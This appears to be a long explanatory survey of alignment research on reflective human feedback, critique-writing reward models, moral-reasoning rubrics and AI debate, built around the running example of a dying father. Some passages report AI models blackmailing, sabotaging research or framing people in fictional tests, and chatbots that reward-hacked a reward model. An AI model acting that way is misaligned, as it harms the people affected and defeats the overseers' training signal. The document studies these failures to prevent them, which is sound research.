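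People may be more willing to agree on a procedure than on a verdict. One survey of about 1,000 Americans, recruited online, asked whether good social policies come from procedures such as democracy, long thought, or a debate between well-intentioned experts. It then asked them to imagine a future society of wise and kind people in which each procedure led to the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still leaned towards accepting every procedure except one of the seven, which was going with whatever their friends and family agreed with.

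This is encouraging but weak evidence. People tend to agree with survey statements, these participants expected most of the procedures to support their views, and no actual abortion policy was at stake. Most also said they wouldn't change their minds about abortion if science showed that a fetus was conscious, or if it showed that a fetus wasn't. They might therefore accept a procedure's result as policy while still thinking it wrong. A developer could reasonably settle for that, but it is less than reflective endorsement.

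### Filtering quick verdicts instead

Developers could also try to improve quick verdicts without asking anyone to reflect on them. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose using controlled experiments to collect intuitions that people hold with confidence, and then filtering out bias. People would then have to justify the remaining intuitions to one another. Where reasonable people still disagreed, the question would go to public debate and politics.

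Their proposal builds on work by Julian Savulescu and others, who suggested applying reflective equilibrium to whole societies. In that version, researchers survey the public and screen the answers for prejudice, and policymakers then look for positions that both the public and the main ethical theories can support.

Filtering would work well for known distortions. If raters prefer whichever answer comes first, the developer can show each pair in both orders. Other filters require the developer to take a moral view. To filter out sympathy for the dying, the developer would have to decide whether it is a bias that makes raters undervalue the truth or a correct response that hurried philosophers undervalue, which is more or less the question the rater was trying to answer. Selecting for confidence doesn't settle it either because, as Kahneman and Klein warn, people can feel sure without being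 right.

### A reward model made from a conversation

Blair and colleagues built a system that does ask people to reflect, and then uses what they said to score new examples. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe how it works:

1. The system shows the user a few varied examples of an AI agent's behavior, and the user says what is good or bad about each one and why.
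2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on, and suggests others they might consider.
3. The user responds to these suggestions. If their view has changed, they go back and revise their earlier comments.
4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the user to explain their verdict on it.
5. The language model rereads the whole conversation whenever it has to judge a new example, and so acts as that person's own reward model.

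To find the example in step 4, the system compares the probabilities that the language model gives to the two possible verdicts:

uncertainty = 1 − |P(good) − P(bad)|

If the model gives "respectful" a probability of 0.55 and "disrespectful" 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.1, and asking the user would probably be a waste of time.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully while gathering apples in a small grid of orchards, some of them owned by others. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone would be hurt whichever way it went. Each participant in both studies then labelled 50 new scenes. Blair and colleagues compared their system with one that collected verdicts and explanations without the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks that learned only from labels.

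| Method | Respectful agent (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network, 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network, everybody's labels pooled | 48% | 77% |

The figures show how often each method predicted a person's labels correctly. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. On respect, participants relied on 12 different features between them, and only two people used exactly the same set, which explains why pooling their labels was useless. The dialogue needed only four examples per person.

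The car study is less encouraging. The dialogue beat explanations alone by 12 points, but with nine participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The small network trained on 30 labels did much better than either. At the participants' pace, 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes, while the dialogue took over 18. The studies used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would probably get more out of the same conversation, but it might also do better with 30 labels.

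Most of the improvement may have come from people explaining views they already had, rather than from reflection. The dialogue gave the language model more text about what each person thought, which would help even if nobody had reconsidered anything. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went back to revise their comments.

A better test would have people label some scenes before the dialogue as well as after it. If the system predicted the earlier labels just as well, it would have learned views that people already held. If it predicted only the later labels well, the dialogue would have changed people's views.

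### Showing people what a model inferred about them

We could apply Korsgaard's test to a reward model by telling people what it has inferred about their values and asking whether they accept the inference. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried something close to this in *From Weights to Words*. They had a language model write reasons for choosing each side of many everyday dilemmas, then condense those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. In another step, they determined where each option fell on each dimension.

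The researchers then asked 450 people to make 20 choices each between actions, saying which was "more ethical or understandable". A preference model limited to the ten named dimensions predicted people's other choices 8.1 percentage points better than one limited to ten random dimensions. Twenty choices are too few to show which of thousands of differences between options mattered to a person, so it helps to rule out most of them in advance.

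Some participants also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each inference, which raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. Another group could change its strength on a five-level scale, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points. At the end, people on average preferred a profile that took account of their corrections to one that didn't.

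That preference is hard to interpret, because people were choosing a description they had just helped to write. In a parallel study about films, people who confirmed or removed inferences also preferred the corrected profile, by a wider margin, but it predicted their choices no better than the other one. They may not have known their own tastes, or the profile may have described the tastes they wished they had.

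With moral choices, the second possibility is not obviously a fault. Suppose the model infers from a rater's clicks that the rater puts comfort before honesty, and the rater, dismayed, deletes that from the profile. The corrected profile may predict the rater's next hurried click less accurately. But if considered verdicts are what count, a developer shouldn't judge the profile by how well it predicts hurried clicks. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy only against quick choices, so we can't tell from their results whether the corrections brought the profile closer to the rater's considered verdicts.

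People can also endorse or reject only what the model shows them. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas include efficiency, financial prudence and creativity, but not kindness or fairness. A rater who chose A because it was kind would have had to call that something like social harmony.

In an earlier project, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to help 500 Americans put their values in their own words. The chatbot interviewed them about how an AI system should respond to contentious requests, including one for advice about an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in that situation and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then saw pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgments linked the values into a network called a moral graph, in which the values most often judged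 wiser ranked highest.

For the father's case, the graph might contain a link from "protect him from pain" to "find out what he still wants to do with his time". Such a link is more promising to collect than a click because it records how people think reflection should change someone's values. About nine in ten participants felt the process represented them well. But agreeing that a change of mind sounds wise is much easier than changing one's own mind, and a chatbot had written up the values that participants compared.

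### Does the guide steer?

In all three projects, a language model chose some of the words people used to reflect. In Blair and colleagues' interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to rethink what respect meant, and the researchers concluded that the suggestions had "actively shaped" people's definitions. They consider this a strength of the method, and it may be one. If the system had pointed out that the father keeps asking about the phone, it would have helped the rater see something real.

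But the same result could arise from people agreeing with whatever the system proposed. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study changed their verdicts depending on which of two cases came first, and a system that picks the examples also picks their order. In experiments on choice blindness, many people defended an answer they hadn't given. Some people would probably adopt a plausible account of their own values from a fluent and attentive chatbot.

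A developer could measure this by randomising the suggestions. Suppose 200 raters discuss the two answers with a guide, which begins by suggesting to half of them that they care about kindness and to the other half that they care about the father's wishes. If 60 of the first hundred and 40 of the second choose A, the opening suggestion determined the verdict of about 20 in every hundred. Raters who had noticed something real in the message should reach the same verdict whatever the guide said first. The developer could also have the guide tell some raters that they hold a randomly chosen value, and count how many accept it.

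Steering would do the most harm if the guide were the chatbot in training or a closely related model. Labels are supposed to correct the chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot tends to overrate gentle answers and passes this tendency on to raters as it helps them reflect, the labels will contain the same mistake, and the raters will sincerely endorse it.

### Where to collect considered verdicts

If a considered verdict takes 15 minutes and a quick one takes a minute, 1,000 hours of work will produce either 4,000 considered verdicts or 60,000 quick ones. For most pairs, quick verdicts are the better use of that time, since a rater doesn't need 15 minutes to reject, for example, a recipe that leaves out the flour.

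The developer could start by collecting both kinds of verdict from the same raters on a small sample of pairs from each topic. If raters changed their minds on 3 per cent of the cooking pairs and 25 per cent of the bereavement pairs, the developer could use quick labels for cooking and look more closely at bereavement.

Some of those changes will have a reason that other people can check, such as the question about the phone. If other raters also switch to B once someone points it out, the considered verdict should replace the quick one. Other changes will depend on which example came first or what the guide suggested, and these give the developer no reason to prefer the later verdict. Recording such a pair as unresolved would be more honest than training on whichever answer the rater favoured when time ran out.

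## Reward models that write a critique before they score

A scalar reward model can score answer B above answer A without showing developers why. A generative reward model, as the critique-writing kind is often called, writes an assessment before it gives its verdict. It might write that answer A is gentler but ignores the father's questions about the phone, and then choose B. Because developers can read the stated reasons, this looks much more like deliberation than a bare score does. But those reasons may not be what led to the verdict, since people can state reasons that played no part in their verdicts, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

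### How the training works

A critique-writing reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict of "A" or "B". Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, on the same labels they would use for a scalar model. The model writes several assessments of each pair, and an assessment earns a reward if its verdict matches the rater's label. Training makes the rewarded assessments more likely and the others less likely. Developers can turn the model's verdicts into scores for training a chatbot, for example by counting how often an answer beats other answers to the same prompt.

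Developers used AI-written criticism in training before these models existed. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers train on the rewritten version. Anthropic still works from written principles, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour it wants from its models. Also in 2022, OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, which helped human raters find mistakes they would otherwise have missed. People still judged the summaries, whereas a critique-writing reward model writes the criticism and also gives the score.

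### A second look

Writing an assessment of every pair is slow, and many pairs are easy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, therefore built a reward model that first gives a one-word verdict and reflects only when it is unsure. They measure its confidence from the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts:

confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

By default, the model skips reflection if the log-odds of the more probable verdict are at least 5. At that threshold, the verdict is about 148 times as probable as the other, with a probability of roughly 99.3 per cent. Confident verdicts matched the labels much more often than unconfident ones.

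A model that reflects on its own verdict might just justify it. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues trained their model on every pair twice, once with its first verdict set to "A" and once with it set to "B". The reward depended only on the final verdict. Always keeping the first verdict would be right exactly half the time, so to earn more reward, the model had to learn to change its verdict when the first one was wrong. Wu had used a similar method as a test, by telling AI judges that they had chosen the answer they had rejected.

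Skipping reflection makes sense when an answer has an obvious flaw, such as a recipe that leaves out the flour, but it is risky when raters share a mistake. If hurried raters nearly always prefer gentle advice about deathbeds, a model trained on their labels may favor answer A with such high confidence that it skips the reflection that could have caught the detail about the phone. A similar design in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would have the same weakness, because it reasons at length only when several quick attempts disagree.

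In branch-and-rethink, which Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present in *Think Twice*, the reward model always reads the answers twice. In the first turn, it picks a few criteria from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and sketches possible problems with each answer. In the second turn, it rereads the answers in light of those problems and gives its verdict. Jiao and colleagues limit the criteria because models that consider all of them at once tend to examine none closely.

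Its training penalises a wrong verdict by 10 points and a wrongly formatted response by 100. The reward does not depend on whether the problems the model described were real.

### Results against scalar models

The CAMEL results allow a fairly direct comparison. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a model distinguishes substance from style, and JudgeBench tests whether it identifies correct answers to difficult problems. The figures show how often each model picked the better answer.

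| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70 billion parameters | 95.1% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Gemma, scalar, 27 billion | 94.3% | 70.0% | 66.5% |
| CAMEL, one-word verdicts only, 14 billion | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| CAMEL, reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| CAMEL, always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

Zhu and colleagues write that CAMEL leads on all three benchmarks, but their table shows scalar models ahead on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the largest scalar model also beats the version of CAMEL that reflects only when unsure. CAMEL's clearest win is on RM-Bench, where reflection raised its score more than nine points above that of its initial one-word verdicts. That gap probably overstates the benefit of reflection a little, because the reinforcement learning did not directly train the initial verdicts.

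*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its model with 8 billion parameters scored 89.2 per cent on RewardBench, below the 93.1 per cent of a scalar Skywork model of the same size. On RM-Bench, it scored 82.7 per cent and the Skywork model 72.1. Written assessments seem to help most when an attractive style could mislead a quick judge. They might therefore help in the case of the dying father, where answer A's warm opening may have misled the rater.

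In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested critique-writing models on seven benchmarks. Their best model averaged 70.3 per cent, compared with 67.4 for the same base model trained only on verdicts. UltraRM, an older scalar model, averaged 63.8 but had the highest score on LitBench, a test of creative writing, though it was effectively tied with EnGRICH, leading by 0.2 points. A written critique may help less when judging which story people enjoy more.

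### Right verdict, wrong reason

If training rewards only the verdict, a bad critique that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a good one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Response A is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while response B explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A reward model correctly prefers A, but its critique bases this preference on the bullet points making A easier to scan.

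Suppose the model writes eight assessments of this pair. Three choose A for its sympathy, three choose A for its bullet points, and two choose B. CAMEL and branch-and-rethink both use a common training method that compares each assessment's reward with the group's average. The table shows these differences, before any rescaling, when a successful assessment earns 1 and any other earns 0.

| Assessment | Rewarding the verdict alone | Requiring a good reason too |
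|---|---|---|
| Chooses A for its sympathy | +0.25 | +0.63 |
| Chooses A for its bullet points | +0.25 | −0.38 |
| Chooses B | −0.75 | −0.38 |

Under the first rule, training encourages both ways of choosing A equally. A developer could reply that bad reasons will eventually lead to wrong verdicts. A model that relies on bullet points will choose the worse answer whenever that answer has the bullet points, and it will lose reward each time. Losing reward would correct the model if the labels included enough such cases and the written reasons guided the verdicts.

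The evidence suggests that reward models that write critiques often give poor reasons even when their verdicts are correct. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare reward models' reasons with a set of reference reasons. On one benchmark, 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match. After training that rewarded only verdicts, that share rose to 47 per cent, even though the model's accuracy improved slightly. The share barely changed for a smaller model.

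A reward model's mismatched reasons may also be a warning about what a chatbot will learn from it. Lai and colleagues trained the same chatbot with two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned higher and higher rewards as its performance on other tests collapsed. This is only one pair of reward models, and they differed in other ways too, but their accuracy did not predict the difference in results.

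For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini wrote the reference reasons to fit a correct label it had been given, so these were rationalisations too, even if they were good ones. For the third, which supplied the figures above, Gemini combined comments from the human raters. Gemini 3 Pro's mismatch rate on that benchmark was only 5.6 per cent, but this means little because Gemini also wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches.

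### Rewarding the reasons too

ReflectRM compares critiques as well as answers. It writes eight critiques of a pair of answers, picks one in which it has high confidence, and compares the others with it. It then decides the verdict by a vote among the critiques that win these comparisons. Qin and colleagues taught the model to judge critiques using pairs in which one critique had led to the right verdict and the other to the wrong one.

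They say this reduces the risk of rewarding rationalisations, because the model only has to learn which of two critiques is more reasonable. But "more reasonable" in this training data means only that the verdict matched the label. If the label favours response A, a critique that chose A for its bullet points would beat a thoughtful one that chose B. The method made verdicts more accurate and less dependent on the order of the answers, but it doesn't reward reasons independently of verdicts.

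A more direct approach is to compare the model's reasons with those of human raters. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke raters' comments into separate reasons, then asked 19 language models to give five reasons for each of their own verdicts. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the same answer. The other answer was too long and never named the product, and o3 cited both faults. o3-mini praised the chosen answer for its emojis and for describing itself as under 100 characters.

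Even the best models gave only about 40 per cent of the raters' reasons. This result may be better than it sounds, because some raters gave up to seven reasons, and a list of five can match at most 71 per cent of seven. A second human rater might not have matched the first very closely either.

Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model by scoring its reasons and its verdict separately and multiplying the two scores, so a wrong verdict or reasons that matched none of the human ones earned no reward. The share of human reasons that the model gave had fallen when they rewarded only its verdicts, but it rose from 25 to 37 per cent with the combined reward. R-Align, which also requires both a correct verdict and a matching reason, cut Qwen3-14B's rate of mismatched reasons from 40 to 29 per cent.

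Few datasets contain human critiques, because critiques take much longer to write than labels. EnGRICH tries to stretch a small number of them further. Li and colleagues used 60,000 labelled pairs, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. From these critiques, one part of the system learned to list the key points that a good assessment of a new pair should cover. Another part checked whether an assessment got each point right, missed it or got it wrong:

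critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the assessment got right, u the number it missed, and e the number it got wrong. An assessment that got three of four points right and missed the other would score 6/7, or 0.86. If it got the fourth point wrong instead, it would score 0.75. Assessments that reach the right verdict receive this score as a bonus.

When Li and colleagues removed the bonus, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17 to 26 per cent. The bonus also seems to help chatbots trained with the reward model. A small chatbot passed 84.8 per cent of an instruction-following test before training. Its score fell to 83.7 per cent after training with a reward model that had learned only from verdicts, but rose to 87.1 per cent after training with EnGRICH.

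### Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A reward model can give the same reasons as people without basing its score on them. It could score response A higher for its bullet points but write about sympathy because it has learned that raters like to see sympathy mentioned. Rewarding better reasons might even teach it to do this.

Conversely, a critique that cites bullet points may accurately describe a bad basis for the reward model's verdict. RRM-32B's critiques may have been accurate in this way, since a chatbot that collapses while earning high rewards has presumably found something superficial to exploit. If so, training RRM-32B to write better critiques without changing its verdicts would only remove a useful warning.

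The results with chatbots are some evidence that this isn't all that happens. A chatbot normally learns only from the reward model's verdicts, not its critiques. So if rewarding reasons leads to better chatbots, as it did with EnGRICH, it must have improved some verdicts. But this doesn't show that any particular critique gives the real reason for its verdict.

A developer could change the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes, as with human raters. This is easier with an AI judge because the developer can start each test afresh, so the model's earlier answer won't influence the new one.

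*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on moral judgment in AI published between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one evaluated models' verdicts, and 33 asked models to justify them. None investigated whether the justifications were the actual basis for the verdicts.

### Scoring moral reasoning

Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating human verdicts as the correct answers to moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. They would rather check that a model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. A developer who took this view would need a way to score moral reasoning without first deciding which conclusion is right.

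For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write criteria for judging how well an AI model reasons about each of 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important.

To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but a label would do much worse because it necessarily favours one conclusion.

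On average, fourteen models from 2025 satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. The gap may partly reflect the scoring, because a model can satisfy a criterion against harmful advice by not giving any. In several model families, smaller models outscored larger ones, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so mentioned more of what the experts wanted.

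Developers can also train on such criteria. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used this reward:

reward = share of positive weight earned − share of negative weight incurred

Suppose the criteria for the father's case give 3 points for noticing that he asks about the phone, 3 for weighing his distress against his chance to mourn, and 2 for suggesting a practical next step, and subtract 3 for advising the man to invent a story about his brother. An answer that notices the phone and suggests a next step, but does nothing else on the list, earns 5/8, or about 0.63, whether it advises telling the father or keeping quiet.

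Since such criteria allow for opposite conclusions, Zhang and colleagues expected training to work better if it encouraged varied answers. They compared four methods that maximize reward with one, FlowRL, that is designed to make a model produce different good answers in proportion to their rewards. The best reward-maximizing method, DAPO, beat FlowRL in every comparison. On the main set of dilemmas, DAPO raised one model's average score from 0.45 to 0.72, while FlowRL raised it to 0.60.

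FlowRL beat two of the other reward-seeking methods every time, so the results may reflect differences between particular algorithms more than the effect of diversity. A small AI judge also supplied the rewards during training, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly.

In the six examples Zhang and colleagues show, high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas were more alike than high-scoring answers to mathematics problems. In another case, a fashion blogger had to choose between an honest review and a brand's favour. Six answers from three training methods, including FlowRL, all recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking to the brand privately.

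Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't necessarily need methods that seek diversity. That seems right if the aim is a high score. But the experts had shown that good arguments for opposite conclusions can score equally well, so similar answers don't show that only one conclusion is reasonable. If millions of people ask one chatbot for advice, they may all get the same compromise even though other answers would also have met the criteria.

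### Training the chatbot on reasons

Developers can also skip the reward model and put reasons directly into the chatbot's training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In these tests, an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did such things after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

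| Training data | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The AI declined to misbehave in both of the first two training sets. The sets differed mainly in how much the AI discussed its ethics and values, so this reasoning seems to explain much of the difference in results, although the instructions used to produce it also encouraged honesty and deference to human decisions.

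The result from the advice data is more impressive because in that data a person faces the dilemma and Claude only advises them. The model trained on it still behaved well when it faced a dilemma itself. Training on cases like the tests improved performance on those cases but didn't fix the wider problem, and the models trained that way did worse than the advice-trained model on a broader set of safety tests.

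To create the advice data, Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view, much as in the original constitutional AI method. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. The drafts already aimed to follow the constitution, so the quality of the reasoning apparently mattered more than whether the data included any.

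Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples of good behaviour with the preference model, the reward model the company used in training. This worked even less well than the training that left bad behaviour at 15 per cent. They think the preference model judged poorly how an AI should behave in such situations. Presumably it had seen few labels about blackmail, just as most reward models have seen few about deathbeds.

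### The dying father again

Suppose a critique-writing reward model reads the man's two-page message and both answers. It notes that the father keeps asking about the phone and that answer A would leave him waiting for his other son to call, so it chooses B.

A written critique adds a good deal to a scalar score, because the developer can read the stated reason for the verdict, check it against the message, and test whether the verdict changes when that reason is removed.

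But during training, the reward still comes from the labels. If 75 of 100 hurried raters chose A, an assessment that chooses A earns a reward three times out of four, whatever it says about the phone, compared with one time in four for B. The model therefore does best by always choosing A. A Bradley-Terry model would at least preserve the 75 to 25 split as a gap of 1.10 between the two scores, whereas rewarding agreement with the labels pushes the critique-writing model towards treating the majority's choice as certain.

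Rewarding the critique as EnGRICH does wouldn't solve this, because only assessments that match the label get the bonus. Suppose the label is A and the bonus equals the critique score. An assessment that chooses A and covers three of the four key points earns 1.86. One that chooses A and covers none earns 1, and a careful one that chooses B because of the phone earns 0. The phone may not even be among the key points if the system didn't learn from the human critiques to look for details like it.

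Li and colleagues withhold the bonus from wrong verdicts because a model might otherwise learn to write good critiques unrelated to its verdicts. This makes sense when the label is reliable, as it usually is for a mathematics problem. But when the label may be a hasty pick, withholding the bonus can penalize the model for a critique that mentions something the rater missed. Criteria like MoReBench's could reward a critique for mentioning the phone whatever the verdict, but somebody would have to write at least 20 criteria for every dilemma. Another option is to have two critics argue opposite sides before a judge, so that one of them always argues for B.

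A cheaper use of critiques is to check the labels. The developer could collect pairs on which a capable model, not yet trained on these labels, disagrees with the majority, and show its critique to a new group of raters. Some of them should see a critique for the other side instead, to test whether people simply follow whatever they read. If raters switch to B when a critique points out the phone, and an equally fluent critique for A doesn't switch them back, the developer has good reason to change the label before training the reward model on it.

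## Debate as a way to reach a verdict

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. If one defends answer A and the other defends answer B, then B has an advocate even when most hurried raters preferred A. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way so that people could judge answers they can't check alone.

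### The procedure

A debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to think of the passport problem or know how to solve it, and only has to judge the outcome of a single line of argument.

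The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make the lie fit everything else the judge can check, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Training debaters to win should make them honest if the claim is true, but will make them better at misleading people if it is false. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

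The judge's decision can be used directly as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had an AI judge assess each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the debater who had proposed an answer, that debater earned 0.75 and its critic earned 0.25. Human judges are too slow to read every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict their decisions. This is also a reward model, but it scores whole debates. After training, the chatbot can answer without holding a debate.

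### What the theory assumes

In the shortest debate, one side makes a statement x and the other makes a reply y. The first side can force a win if:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, and H is 1 if the judge sides with the first debater. The formula means that some statement x still convinces the judge after every possible reply y. Suppose the debater for answer B speaks first and each side can say one of two things. The table shows which answer the judge would choose.

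| Opening for B | Reply: "The news would only hurt him" | Reply: "He wouldn't want to know" |
|---|---|---|
| "He keeps asking whether the phone has rung" | B | B |
| "People have a right to the truth" | B | A |

The debater for B should open with the phone, because that opening holds up against either reply. The judge sees only one exchange, but if both sides play well, its result also depends on the replies they considered but didn't use.

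Longer debates can settle much harder questions. Suppose a debater claims to have counted the prime numbers below a billion. The judge can't recount them, but the opponent can say which half of the range contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After about 30 rounds the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

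Perfect play is a demanding assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory lets the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. They designed procedures in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, which is far smaller. Real debaters may also face obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that the side with the wrong answer can build a long, complicated argument to which the other side finds no short, simple rebuttal.

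The theorem also takes for granted that the judge gets the last step right.

### Can a judge recognise the right moral answer?

Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what the judge believes. Many moral disputes also include questions of fact like this. Anyone can reread the man's message to see whether it mentions the phone, or reread answer B to see whether it tells him to break the news or only helps him decide. A debate can correct a verdict by drawing the judge's attention to these facts.

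Other disputes are about how much something matters. Even if both debaters agree that the father is waiting for a call and that the truth would upset him, the judge still has to weigh his distress against his chance to mourn. If we define the right answer as whatever the judge would say after the best possible debate, then a bad judge's verdict counts as right too. Suppose the judge in the table mistakenly thought nothing could justify causing a dying man pain. The top left verdict would change to A, no opening for B would be safe, and the debate would reach the answer that follows from the judge's mistake.

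Irving and colleagues raise the related problem that a debate follows one line of argument, whereas many judgments depend on several considerations at once. One debater can summarise them all and let the other attack the weakest part, but this clearly works only if the considerations combine in a simple way, such as addition. Moral considerations often don't. The father's likely distress might count heavily against telling him if he has asked to be spared bad news, and much less if he asks for his son every hour.

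They also doubted that success with simple factual questions would carry over to complex moral ones, because people may not give up their initial moral sentiment even if it is wrong. However, their procedure lets a debater win by showing that a question can't be settled. For example, a debater could argue that neither answer is better until somebody finds out what the father would want. A forced choice between A and B can't record that conclusion. The judge would have to demand good reasons for this argument, or every debater would make it.

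### Other people's reasons

Haidt expected other people's reasons to change verdicts more often than private reflection does. The failed replications of Paxton, Ungar and Greene's 2012 incest experiment suggest that one good argument may not be enough to change a verdict. Experiments with AI debaters provide more evidence, although most of them concern questions of fact.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides or one GPT-4o adviser, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for an assigned side, which was wrong about half the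 time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate.

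| Judge and subject | With a debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | 84.8% → 90.4% | not tested |

Other people's reasons change verdicts, but not always for the better. In the COVID-19 study, people switched answers in 24 to 28 per cent of debates and in 35 to 38 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. When the adviser argued against someone's correct answer, that person kept it only 49 per cent of the time. Having an opponent argue against the adviser seems to make people change their minds less often but more accurately.

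Both results with human judges have weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues chose their 51 debate judges from people who had already worked with the single adviser, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. That could explain some of debate's advantage, though the two groups started with similar accuracy. In the 2026 study, people who started at 41.3 per cent accuracy would have reached about 50 just by guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small, the final 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing or the single adviser's 48.8. But another group, who read debates before discussing them, also improved, from 52 to 63 per cent.

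Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related topics. People who read a debate on one topic and then answered a question about another scored 58.4 per cent, compared with 50.6 before. But the p-value was 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so this result alone is not evidence that the benefit carries over.

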